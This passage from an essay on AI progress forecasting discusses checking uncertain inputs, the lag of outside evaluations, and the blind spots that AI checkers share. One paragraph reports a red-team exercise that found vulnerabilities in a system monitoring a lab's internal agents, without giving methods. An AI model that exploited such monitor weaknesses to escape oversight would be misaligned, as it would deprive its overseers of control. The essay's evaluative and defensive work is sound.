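| Outside testers' scores only | 1.40 | 2.9 years |

The survey has the smallest weight but moves the date by almost four months, while the internal scores move it by less than one. The forecaster should therefore check the survey first, unless it is much harder to check or much less likely to be wrong. A reasonable way to rank the inputs is to multiply each one's effect on the date by the chance that it is false, then divide by the effort needed to check it.

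A forecast that leaves out unverified inputs could be badly out of date, because companies' private data may be the best available evidence of recent progress. Publishing the dates forecast with and without those inputs lets readers judge between them. In the example, readers would see that the seven-month difference comes from figures that no outsider has checked.

Forecasters need to keep labels up to date, because a source can be discredited after the forecast comes out. If each number links to its source, the forecaster can remove a withdrawn result and publish the new predicted date the same day, with a version number and a list of changes.

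### Can verification keep up?

The most common objection to independent verification is that AI advances too quickly for it. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it had time to double once during those weeks. The finding that those models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold was partly out of date when it was published.

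Much of that delay is avoidable. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its separate assessment of acceleration a week later, so evaluators who are already in place can report quickly. Software can trace numbers and compare papers with logs within hours. Repeating large experiments is still slow, and forecasters will often have to use those results unverified. A late check is still useful because a trend line contains years of old points, and an error in any of them affects the next forecast.

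Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An evaluator whose agreement covers only one visit cannot confirm later repairs.

Fast checking will rely heavily on AI, and AI checkers may share the faults of AI authors. Two checkers can seem to offer a way of measuring what they miss. If one finds *a* false results, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is

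N = *ab*/*m*.

If one checker finds 30 false results, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 (30 × 24 ÷ 18). Together they have found 36, so about four remain undetected. But the formula assumes that the checkers miss false results independently. If neither could detect misattributed numbers, the estimate would still be 40 however many there were, and the checkers would seem more thorough than they were.

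A laboratory can test for this by planting known kinds of false results and counting how many the checker catches. A checker that catches 45 of 50 invented numbers but only 15 of 50 misattributed ones is weak at detecting misattribution. The test covers only the faults that someone thought to plant, which is also a reason to prefer checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as fixed programs, reruns with new seeds and proofs checked in Lean. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a simple word-matching program with Claude Opus 5.5, the program accepted far fewer misattributed numbers than the model did.

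The objection with the highest stakes is that requiring verification could delay a true warning. Suppose a needless precaution would cost $1 million, while waiting two months to check a true warning would cause $20 million in expected harm. By the earlier rule for weighing false alarms against missed ones, acting now is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Very few credible warnings would fall below that threshold, so a regulator or company should often act before the check is finished, especially if it can reverse the precaution later.

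Results that justify relaxing a safeguard need stricter verification, because the harm comes from believing them too soon. But forecasters who accept alarming results unchecked and verify only reassuring ones will forecast dates that are too early for AI progress, even if agents' errors are equally likely in either direction. A regulator can sensibly act on a warning that has a 10% chance of being true, but a forecaster should still give it a weight of 10%.
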